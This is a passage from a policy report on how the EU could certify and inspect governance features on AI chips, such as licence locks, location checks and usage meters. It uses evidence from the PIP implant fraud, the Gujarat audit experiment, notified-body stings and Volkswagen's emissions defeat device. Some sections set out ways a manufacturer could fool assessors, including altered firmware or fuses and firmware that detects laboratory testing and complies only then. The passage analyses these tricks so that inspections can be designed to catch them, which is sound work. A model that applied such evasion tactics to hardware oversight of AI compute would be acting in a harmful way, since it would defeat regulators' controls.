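- **Different fuses.** It burns, or leaves intact, a microscopic fuse that switches the lock off. The circuits are otherwise identical.
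- **Different circuits.** It changes the chip's layout so that some data bypasses the lock.

An assessor who reviewed the files and toured a factory that had prepared for the visit would probably miss all three, because the files would describe the approved chip and the production line could make approved chips that day.

Unannounced visits would help less with chips than with implants. PIP had to hide containers of gel, but a chip manufacturer could hide a firmware file in seconds, or load it at another site. Many chip designers hire other companies to make, test and package their chips. An assessor would need the right to visit these contractors without notice, as notified bodies can visit a medical device company's suppliers. Even then, if the designer released a new chip every year, one random visit every five years would coincide with the production of only about one generation in five.

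Comparing materials with products could still reveal chips that the manufacturer had left off a regulator's register. Chipmakers cut chips from discs of silicon called wafers. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 chips, and 70% of the chips work:

10,000 × 60 × 0.7 = 420,000 chips

If the designer has registered only 400,000 chips, it needs to explain the other 20,000. It might have overestimated the share of chips that work, so the assessor would need the factory's test records. If a separate company owns the factory, the assessor can compare the two companies' figures, which makes fraud harder unless the companies cooperate. This method cannot detect altered firmware or fuses, because an altered chip uses the same amount of silicon.

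For firmware, it would be more useful to require a second signature from the assessor, much like the outside approval of updates in the FlexHEG proposal. The manufacturer could then load only versions that both had signed, unless it had changed the circuits or fuses that check the signatures. Physical tests would have fewer kinds of fraud to detect.

### Buying chips at random

The most direct defence against a PIP-style fraud is to test products that the manufacturer did not choose. AFSSAPS recommended sampling implants from distributors and hospitals as well as factories. An assessor could buy chips anonymously through ordinary dealers, or pick them from shipments to customers.

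It would then compare each one with a specimen kept from the original examination. It could read the chip's firmware version and fuse settings, but a chip built to deceive might report these falsely, so the assessor should also load an expired licence and check that the chip stops. A laboratory could cut open a few chips and compare their circuits with the approved layout.

The number of chips needed depends on how widespread the fraud is. If the assessor picks chips at random from a large number, it needs the following samples for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip:

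| Share of chips altered | Chips to test | Cost at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $150,000 |
| 10% | 29 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about $90 million |

PIP used the wrong gel in most of its implants, so a laboratory that compared the gel in even five randomly chosen implants with the declared gel would almost certainly have discovered the fraud. A chip manufacturer that disabled the lock in half its chips would be equally easy to catch. Testing would cost less than the table suggests, because most of the tests leave the chip intact and the assessor could resell it.

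The assessor would probably miss chips altered for a single customer, as with random sampling under module F. The assessor would do better to take some chips from every large customer's order, and more from orders to countries with a high risk of diversion. If every chip in an order were altered, testing one would be enough to detect the alteration.

Secret purchases of advanced AI chips may also be difficult, because the designers often know who their large customers are and may have a waiting list. If a new company ordered eight chips, the manufacturer could suspect that it was an assessor and make sure it received good ones. A right to open shipments after the manufacturer has packed them would avoid this problem, but the assessor would need the authority to do so outside the EU.

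The manufacturer could also ship a compliant chip and disable its lock with a firmware update after the chip has cleared customs and reached the customer. The assessor would therefore also need samples from working data centres, and the customer would have to let it remove chips that might be in the middle of a training run. Even then, the assessor would need tests that the firmware could not detect.

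## Does it matter who pays the assessor?

Surprise visits and randomly chosen samples cost a notified body money and annoy the client that chose it and pays its fees. The clearest evidence on whether this conflict of interest distorts assessors' findings comes from polluting factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

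Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, picked about half at random and made four changes for that half:

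1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

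The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
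| Dust readings just under the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors seem to have favoured figures in this range because a plant could then pass without looking implausibly clean.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

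Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of this drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the difference shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

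The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, but less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded it by less than half. Plants with small breaches therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Similarly, an honest report on a weak licence lock would achieve little if export officials ignored it.

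### Was it the money?

The experiment can't show how much it matters who pays, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. There is some evidence that tying auditors' pay to accuracy had an effect of its own, since reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped at the start of the second year, when that change took effect. But the researchers did not randomise it separately, so something else might have contributed to the jump.

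Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work only together. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known to be lenient would still win customers if firms chose their own auditors.

According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat since 2015, and the plants again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. This seems a sensible compromise, since an auditor that receives the same fee whatever it reports has little reason to please the plant. However, the experiment tested payment from a central pool, so its results don't show how well the later statewide policy works.

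An assessor's work is also harder to check on chips than on factories. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading and compare the numbers. If a second laboratory breaks a licence lock that the first one passed, the first may have been careless, or it may have done good work and missed a subtle flaw, as happened with EUCLEAK. A chip assessor can also please a client without inventing results, by ending its search for flaws early.

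One remedy is to plant faults for the assessor to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an agent secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A regulator could add ten known faults to the firmware it sends for evaluation, and base part of the laboratory's pay on how many it finds. This would expose a lazy assessor, but it would be a weaker test of whether a diligent one could discover a new kind of attack. The manufacturer might also have to help prepare the faulty firmware, and could then warn the laboratory.

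### A hip implant that didn't exist

The EU relies mainly on rules about conduct. Besides the limits on consultancy and on pay linked to results, Decision 768/2008 requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability. Their staff must keep what they learn secret from everyone except the national authorities.

A notified body's evaluation report usually stays in its files, whereas in Gujarat every audit report went to the regulator. This secrecy makes it easier for a manufacturer to hand over a confidential design, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing poor work.

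In 2012, the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested how notified bodies behaved towards a potential client. Their undercover reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries about a fictitious metal hip. They had based it on a recalled implant, and the dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the reporters found that:

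- prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000;
- some bodies were willing to omit crucial tests, and only a few would have insisted on a clinical study;
- a Slovak body, EVPU, offered to "cross the line" and give advice;
- a Hungarian body stated that its clients rarely failed, if ever.

Bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval, and the Czech body's fee depended on whether the hip passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*.

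Independence rules can also fail when everyone follows their wording. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes three legally separate companies that the reporters found in a Seoul office block while pursuing their licence. All three worked under one umbrella organisation. One did notified-body work, and the other two advised manufacturers on getting approval.

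The accused bodies disputed some of this. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that ITC, the Czech body, said it had complied with the law. SGS, a testing company whose Budapest office the reporters had visited, said it would have found the hip's problems in its technical review and refused the mark. SGS may be right, because the approvals were provisional and the reporters never took the hip through a full assessment. The investigation is better evidence of how some bodies competed for clients than of how many dangerous implants they certified.

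The rules against shopping around have a gap. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once, but it can first ask a dozen for quotations, learn which tests each would require, and choose the least demanding body, without anyone recording a refusal. A chip designer could do the same by asking each laboratory how many weeks it would spend attacking the licence lock.

In a later sting, the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten convinced notified bodies that netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh, according to Med-Tech News.

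### What governments and manufacturers complain about

These cases all concern medical devices, and the EU has since tightened the rules for them. But complaints about notified bodies extend beyond medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on revising the New Legislative Framework, and gave the "inadequate practices of notified bodies" as one reason.

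The *Non-paper of FI, NL, PT, SE on the upcoming European Product Act* (2026) states that notified bodies still differ in quality, as do the national accreditation bodies that vet many of them. Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden want accreditation to become compulsory, with few exceptions, to stop companies from shopping around.

Some of the notified bodies' customers agree that supervision is too weak. *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (2026), by Orgalim, a trade association for European technology manufacturers, draws attention to "letterbox" bodies, which assessors from outside the EU set up to obtain a designation. Such a body may have no permanent full-time staff in the country that appointed it, and may send all its work to the parent company. If it assessed an AI chip, a secret design could leave the EU without the authorities' knowledge.

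Orgalim wants notified bodies to keep key decisions in-house and the Commission to have the power to act against bad notified bodies. Its members would benefit if competitors could no longer buy easy certificates, but they would also face stricter assessors, which makes the complaint more credible. Orgalim still wants self-declaration, not outside assessment, to be the default.

The overall record is better than these complaints suggest. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) concluded that the framework had achieved all its objectives, including a stronger system of conformity assessment. But the Commission relied heavily on interviews, consultations and case studies. These are a poor way to find lenient assessors, because a manufacturer that got its certificate easily has no reason to complain.

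### Reputation, accreditation and liability

Assessors can reply that issuing a bad certificate would hurt them more than losing a client. Their business depends on their reputation, accreditation bodies inspect their work, and victims can sue them.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even in Gujarat's corrupt audit market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Reputation works best when whoever relies on a certificate can insist on a good assessor. A bank that buys card chips wants a strict laboratory because it loses money if thieves break the chips. The buyer of a chip with a licence lock may prefer a lenient laboratory, so a regulator would have to insist on a strict one, for example by refusing certificates from any laboratory whose approved locks kept failing.

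Accreditation is better at showing whether an assessor can do the work than whether it will risk offending a client. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)679* (2022) gives common standards across the EU as one reason for relying on accreditation. Orgalim suggests that accreditation bodies also consider whether assessors take part in round-robin tests, in which several laboratories test identical samples. For chips, these tests could reveal a laboratory that regularly missed attacks the others found.

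TÜV Rheinland's long court battle over PIP's breast implants shows that the threat of liability is real, though there may be nobody who can claim damages over governance features. Insurance also reduces the threat to the assessor, although an insurer might raise premiums for an assessor that kept making mistakes.

### When one client provides most of the work

Nvidia dominates the supply of AI chips, and few other companies design advanced ones. A laboratory that specialises in AI chips might therefore have only four clients, one of which provides 70% of its fees. The laboratory could not afford to lose that client, and both sides would know it. By contrast, a notified body with 200 boiler makers of equal size as clients would lose 0.5% of its fees if one left.

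A large testing company could survive the loss, because it also certifies lifts and toys. But its chip team might not, and that team's engineers would decide how hard to attack the next chip.

Nvidia could also come to depend on its assessor. If only one notified body in Europe were qualified to assess AI chips, Nvidia could not threaten to switch to another, and the body could charge whatever it liked. Fixed fees would help. In Gujarat, they stopped auditors from demanding extra money once a plant had no alternative.

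Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, with few auditors, because reputation matters more there. They add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. A reputation for strictness is also less useful when there are few clients, because an auditor has hardly anyone else to attract.

Confidentiality gives a chip designer more power over the assessor it pays, because the assessor depends on the designer for circuit layouts, source code and engineers who can explain them. A designer that resented a tough evaluation could answer the next set of questions slowly and incompletely without breaking any rule. Rival designers might also refuse to use the same laboratory unless separate teams handled their chips, which would be difficult with so few experts.

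Some of the best candidates for these teams would be former employees of the companies they assessed, and they might hope to go back. Decision 768/2008 sets no waiting period for such moves, so a law on governance features should add one.

### Other ways to appoint and pay assessors

A regulator could weaken this dependence in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main difficulty with AI chips |
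|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | A lenient body can win the contract |
| Random assignment | A draw among qualified laboratories | The manufacturer or a central pool, at a fixed fee | Few laboratories to draw from |
| Levy-funded pool | The regulator | All chip designers, through a levy | The largest designer pays most of the levy |
| Public laboratory | The law | Taxpayers or a levy | Salaries, and foreign buyers' distrust |
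| Resident assessors | The company or the regulator | The company or a central pool | Assessors may grow close to the people they assess |

**Random assignment** would have fewer assessors to choose from than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year. With two qualified laboratories, a designer would have an even chance of getting the one it preferred. But it still could not dismiss the laboratory it was assigned, and this may matter more than the randomness, which mainly prevents the regulator from playing favourites.

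Changing assessors every year would be wasteful, because a new team might need months to understand a GPU. Each change would also expose the design to another group of outsiders. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning about a client, and three years might be reasonable for chips.

A levy need not be large. If designers sold a million chips a year at $30,000 each, a levy of 0.1% would cost $30 per chip and raise $30 million. This could pay several laboratories to attack the same design and also buy some chips at random. The regulator would have to set the rate in law for several years. Otherwise, a designer that paid most of the levy could lobby to cut it after an unwelcome result.

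A levy could also fund the outside operator that CSET proposed for location checks.

**A public laboratory** would have no clients to lose. The United States already uses a public agency to assess medical devices (Cohen 2012, *Notified bodies*). But public bodies also make mistakes. Germany's cybersecurity agency certified the Infineon code with the ROCA flaw, and the French health agency went almost nine years without inspecting PIP. A public laboratory would also have to compete with chip designers for engineers, and foreign buyers might distrust it even more than a private one.

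The EU could also use public experts to check private assessors. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety and performance of medical AI devices?* explains that national authorities have to review notified bodies' assessments of clinical evidence and verify their conclusions. A small public team could do the same for chips by repeating some of a laboratory's attacks, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

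**Resident assessors** would work inside the company, as government examiners do at some large banks. At a chip designer, they could read the source code on the company's own computers, so fewer confidential files would have to leave the building.

Residents could also follow firmware changes from week to week, which a laboratory that evaluates one version a year can't do. But they would need access to the factories and contractors too, because even if the design they see in the office is sound, the company may ship something different.

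Residents would get to know the people whose work they criticise. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so rotating residents every few years would be a sensible precaution.

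A chip designer that admitted residents voluntarily could make them leave after a damaging report, or choose more agreeable ones next time. For residents to be independent, a regulator would have to appoint them, pay them from the levy and have the legal power to keep them at the company.

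## Volkswagen's emissions software and the checks made after sale

A product that detects when it is being tested can mislead even an assessor who has no financial tie to the manufacturer. By 2015, Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars, about 8.5 million of them in Europe, with software that recognised the approval test, kept pollution low during it, and let pollution rise on the road. Chips run software too, so a manufacturer could try to make a governance feature work properly only during testing.

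### How a car recognised its own test

In an emissions test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The European test at the time lasted about 20 minutes and covered 11 km. The pattern was public and did not resemble a real journey.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched an emissions test, the car ran its emission controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back and emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Always running the controls in full would have used more fuel or cleaning fluid and worn out some parts sooner.

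Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation that expected American diesel cars to do well. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California. The American limit was about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat both met it in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally met the limit on the road as well, so the equipment and the routes were unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.

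The researchers published their results in May 2014 but did not know the cause. Volkswagen blamed a technical fault when it spoke to American regulators, and it recalled cars for a software update, which helped little. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

### Why the approval authorities missed it

A public type-approval authority in one member state approves a car model for the whole EU, and organisations called technical services carry out or witness the tests. EU law uses this system for cars instead of notified bodies. Germany's authority, the KBA, approved many of the affected Volkswagens. The manufacturer paid the technical service and often provided the laboratory.

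This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't fully explain the failure. An honest engineer who ran the prescribed test would have got a passing result every time. The EPA, a public agency with its own laboratory, also missed the software for years.

The EU had banned such "defeat devices" in 2007 without giving authorities a good way to find them. In 2011, European Commission scientists reported that diesel cars emitted on average two to four times the limit on the road. The usual explanation, that the laboratory test was unrealistic, was true, but it also gave authorities an innocent reason not to investigate further. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban.

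Someone who knew what to look for could have exposed the fraud by reading the software. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues published an automated search of about 900 versions of engine firmware, which found a potential defeat device in more than 400. But they built the search after Volkswagen's confession, using known examples, which an assessor with a new chip would not have.

### What the EU changed in 2018

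Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added checks on cars already on the market and gave the Commission powers of its own.

| Weakness before | Rule now |
|---|---|
| Authorities rarely tested cars after sale | Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and at least five a year |
| Checks could consist mostly of paperwork | A state that does more than five checks must make emissions tests at least 20% of its minimum |
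| A government might protect its own car industry | The Commission can test vehicles itself and require recalls across the EU |
| Penalties varied between countries | The Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle, unless a member state has already penalised it |
| Assessors could not see the software | Approval authorities and technical services have a right of access to software and algorithms |

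Separate rules introduced road tests with portable equipment, similar to what the West Virginia researchers used.

The minimum number of checks is small. A country with 2.8 million new registrations a year has to do 70, including 14 emissions tests. This could still be enough to expose another case like Volkswagen's, because every car of an affected model had the software and a road test of any one of them would have shown the excess emissions.

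The same ratio of checks to sales would probably miss a small share of altered chips. A manufacturer that sold a million chips a year would be subject to 25 checks. If 1% of the chips were altered, a random sample of 25 would include at least one altered chip only about 22% of the time.

### How a chip could behave differently in a laboratory

A chip being tested in a laboratory may be connected to seven other chips instead of thousands. It runs short programs from a standard list, and its usage counter is near zero. Firmware could use any of these signs to detect testing and comply with the rules only then.

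| Feature | In the laboratory | In the data centre | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Takes at least 1 ms to sign a reply | Signs in 0.2 ms, so the landmark subtracts too much and the chip can be 120 km farther away | Time the replies from beside the server |
| Usage metering | Counts all its work | Leaves out some work when linked to more than 1,000 chips | Run a job of known size across the full system |
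| Licence lock | Stops when the allowance runs out | Ignores the allowance after 1,000 hours of use | Let a licence run out on a chip that has been in service for months |

Attestation, as in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, would not reveal a defeat device, because it only confirms that a chip runs the expected firmware. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software on the test rollers and on the road. A chip with a defeat device in its approved firmware would pass attestation both during testing and after sale.

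Tests on installed chips need not cost much. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, taking 299 chips out of service for an hour costs about $900 in lost rent. Stopping one chip in the middle of a training run is more expensive, because the others may have to wait for it. With 10,000 chips in the run, an hour's delay would cost $30,000. The owner would prefer inspectors to use an idle server, but firmware could recognise that the server is idle. So inspectors would have to run some tests during ordinary work and change the test programs often.

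Outsiders could do some of this testing without an inspector's powers, as the West Virginia researchers did by testing cars on the road. Similarly, a researcher could rent chips from a cloud company, run a program of known size and compare its size with the meter's count, provided the cloud company let customers see the signed readings.

These tests work best against a manufacturer that has deceived its customers. Most Volkswagen drivers did not know about the software, so they had no reason to hide it. A data centre that wants an inaccurate meter could load accurate settings before an inspection and change them back afterwards. To catch this, an inspector needs either to see records that the owner can't erase or to arrive without warning. Tachograph owners know in advance about the workshop inspection due every two years.

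### How many products authorities check now

European market surveillance authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023, according to the Commission figures that Ashton reports. For an EU population of about 450 million:

102 × 450 ≈ 46,000 products a year

That covers everything from face cream to lifts. The Commission called market surveillance "insufficient" and criticised uneven performance between countries.

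Customs officers check a falling share of imports. They carried out 203 product checks per million imports in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82, or about one in 12,000, in 2024. The total number of checks may still have risen, because low-value parcels more than tripled over the same period, from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion. If the number of those parcels approximates total imports, checks rose from about 280,000 to 380,000. Customs also choose what to check by risk, so they might check AI servers more often than low-value parcels, but these figures don't show whether they do.

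Authorities mostly look at consumer goods. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that their coordinated "sweep" that year covered nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. The sweep checked whether listings gave required information, such as a responsible person in the EU, which did not require a laboratory. From April to June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large marketplaces, and laboratories found 84% of the products they tested dangerous. The rate was high because authorities chose products likely to fail, so it is a poor estimate for products in general.

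Ashton notes that Orgalim wants a new EU authority to check products intended for businesses, because national authorities concentrate on consumer products. AI chips are a clear example of a business product that gets neglected. A team that tests consumer products such as prams would lack the equipment to attack a chip's key store and the staff to interpret the result. EU law lets the Commission designate shared testing facilities where laboratories are scarce. For chips, that would make more sense than building 27 national facilities.

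Market surveillance authorities have strong powers over the products they do examine. Under the EU's 2019 regulation, they can buy samples under a false identity, take them apart to see how they work and demand access to embedded software. These powers would help against a manufacturer that sold chips with a disabled licence lock. But the authorities' right to enter premises does not extend to a data centre that only uses its chips, so they could buy a new chip more easily than they could examine an installed one.

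### How many checks the United States can do abroad

Staff from BIS, the American export-control agency, visit foreign buyers to check that exported goods are where they should be and are being used for the purpose stated in the licence. EU product authorities lack this power. BIS completed about 1,500 of these end-use checks worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time, across all types of controlled products.

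BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in the mid-2020s, and a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Embassy staff and agents sent from the United States also do some checks, but one officer could hardly keep track of the data centres in Malaysia, let alone the rest of the region.

Suppose BIS used 150 checks a year, a tenth of its total, on randomly chosen buyers of AI chips. If 1% of buyers were smuggling, BIS would have about a 78% chance of visiting at least one smuggler. But among 1,000 buyers, ten would be smugglers, and 150 visits would reach one or two of them on average. The checks would therefore be much more likely to find one smuggler than to stop most of the smuggling.

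A check also depends on the host government. BIS can't visit a company in China without the commerce ministry's cooperation. BIS responded in October 2022 with a policy that if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list that makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin to move the company to a stricter list. BIS can therefore act without proving that the company did anything wrong. The threat works on a company that wants to buy more American chips, but a shell company that has already shipped its chips to China can ignore it.

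### How many chips would be enough?

If a share *p* of all chips is bad and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of missing every bad one is:

(1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, the chance of finding none has to be 5% or less, which gives the figures of 299 and 2,995 random purchases. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

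These figures assume that the test always recognises a bad chip. Suppose it recognises only half of them, perhaps because the firmware sometimes detects the test:

| Share of bad chips | Checks needed if the test catches every bad chip | Checks needed if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Even 2,995 checks would be only about 6.5% of the 46,000 that European authorities already do each year. That many would be manageable, though checking a chip would take much more skill than checking a label.

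How inspectors choose the chips matters more than how many they test. Suppose one of 100 equally sized data centres has altered all its chips, so that 1% of all chips are altered. If inspectors visit ten centres at random and test 30 chips in each, they test 300 chips but have only a 10% chance of visiting the centre with the altered chips. Testing one chip in each of 95 centres would raise that chance to 95% with less than a third of the tests, but it would require 85 more site visits.

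Diversion causes a worse problem, because inspectors can't reach the chips they most want to see. Suppose a manufacturer exports 100,000 chips and smugglers take 5,000 of them to China. Inspectors ask the remaining owners to show them 299 chips and find all of them in order. The formula then suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the chips are missing. The true figure is 5%, which the inspectors missed because they sampled only chips that nobody had smuggled.

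Inspectors could fix this by picking 299 serial numbers from the manufacturer's sales records before contacting anyone, then asking each owner to produce those chips. A chip that the owner can't or won't produce would count as a failure. If 5% of all the chips were gone, about 15 of the 299 would be missing, and the chance that all 299 would be present is less than one in a million. Each chip should also sign a fresh challenge with its secret key, because a smuggler could put an old serial number on a borrowed or broken chip.

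This fix depends on complete, up-to-date records. It would miss chips that the manufacturer never registered, and outdated records might send inspectors to a company that had already resold its chips honestly. The sale would look like smuggling until someone traced it. Inspectors would still have to find the missing chips, and a sample would only let them estimate how many there are.

### The European Product Act

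The EU is preparing to reform the checks made before and after sale. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission grouped three reviews under the name European Product Act. They cover the rules on market surveillance, the rules on standards, and the New Legislative Framework, which governs notified bodies. The Commission planned to make proposals on all three in the third quarter of 2026.

The Commission has so far presented only the part on standards, which it released on 6 October. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The Commission also wants to use interim results as evidence of conformity and, under certain conditions, technical specifications from outside the EU system. These specifications could matter more for governance features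 than the shorter schedule, because they might be ready sooner.

The Commission had planned to present the part on notified bodies and market surveillance in October, but Soares (2026), in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*, reported on 25 November that it was delayed.

A draft leaked in September gives some idea of its contents. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026) lists liability for online marketplaces, a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026) reports that the same draft would require a company established in the EU to take legal responsibility for each imported product. Marketplaces would also have to verify that products carry a "digital product passport", an electronic record of a product's identity and compliance, or another record that names the manufacturer.

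If a passport recorded each chip's serial number and certified firmware version, inspectors could use it to draw their samples. But it wouldn't show where the chip was, and a smuggler would have no reason to update it.

The fee would help to pay for inspections and would depend on their estimated cost, with a lower rate for bulk imports than for single parcels. A lower bulk rate makes sense for T-shirts, which are much alike. AI servers also arrive in bulk, but testing one properly could take a specialised laboratory weeks. Servers would need their own rate, or importers of cheap parcels would end up paying for the laboratory's work.

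Most of this responds to e-commerce, particularly from Chinese platforms such as Temu. According to Soares, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu often penalises only one of a seller's stores, leaving the seller free to continue through others. Temu disputes the findings. Officials who control chip exports have the same difficulty with shell companies, since blacklisting one does little if its owners can register another.

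### What might change for notified bodies

In May 2026, France joined Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden in calling for compulsory accreditation of notified bodies. In their joint paper, they also asked the Commission to improve national accreditation bodies' reviews of one another and suggested that these bodies could pool their expertise (Council of the European Union, *The European Product Act as cornerstone of the Single Market*, 2026). For AI chips, a few accreditation experts could then vet candidate notified bodies from every member state, which is more realistic than finding such experts in each country.

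The five governments also want clearer rules on products that change after sale, including those with software, and on which parts an assessor must re-examine. Such rules would address one of the main difficulties with chip firmware. The Commission does not have to include these requests, however, and Tanti's account of the draft mentions no changes for notified bodies.

### Would an EU authority help?

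France called for an EU market surveillance authority in December 2025. Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope also support one, as long as it doesn't duplicate national authorities, according to Ashton. The five governments are more cautious. They think it could help with sharing data and dealing with imports, but want the Commission to justify its mandate and explain who would pay for it.

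In October 2026, TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, proposed a broader body called the "EU Product Compliance Agency". The association argues that countries apply, supervise and enforce the same product rules differently. Its members have a commercial interest in how the EU supervises assessors, but the history of lenient notified bodies supports the argument.

It may also be premature to build a new institution before anyone has worked out why the present system falls short. Ashton points out that the Commission scheduled its evaluation of the current market surveillance rules for the last quarter of 2026, after the date for its proposal to replace them. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, had already concluded in April that the problems lay in enforcement, not in the rules.

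For AI chips, the advantage of an EU authority is fairly clear. Few people can test a licence lock, and one well-paid team would do it better than 27 small ones. The authority could also act against a manufacturer that a national government wanted to protect, as the Commission now can with cars. But it would need powers that the 2019 regulation doesn't give national authorities, above all the right to enter a data centre and test chips already in use. That right would not extend to Malaysia, where inspections would still depend on BIS's few officers and the Malaysian government.
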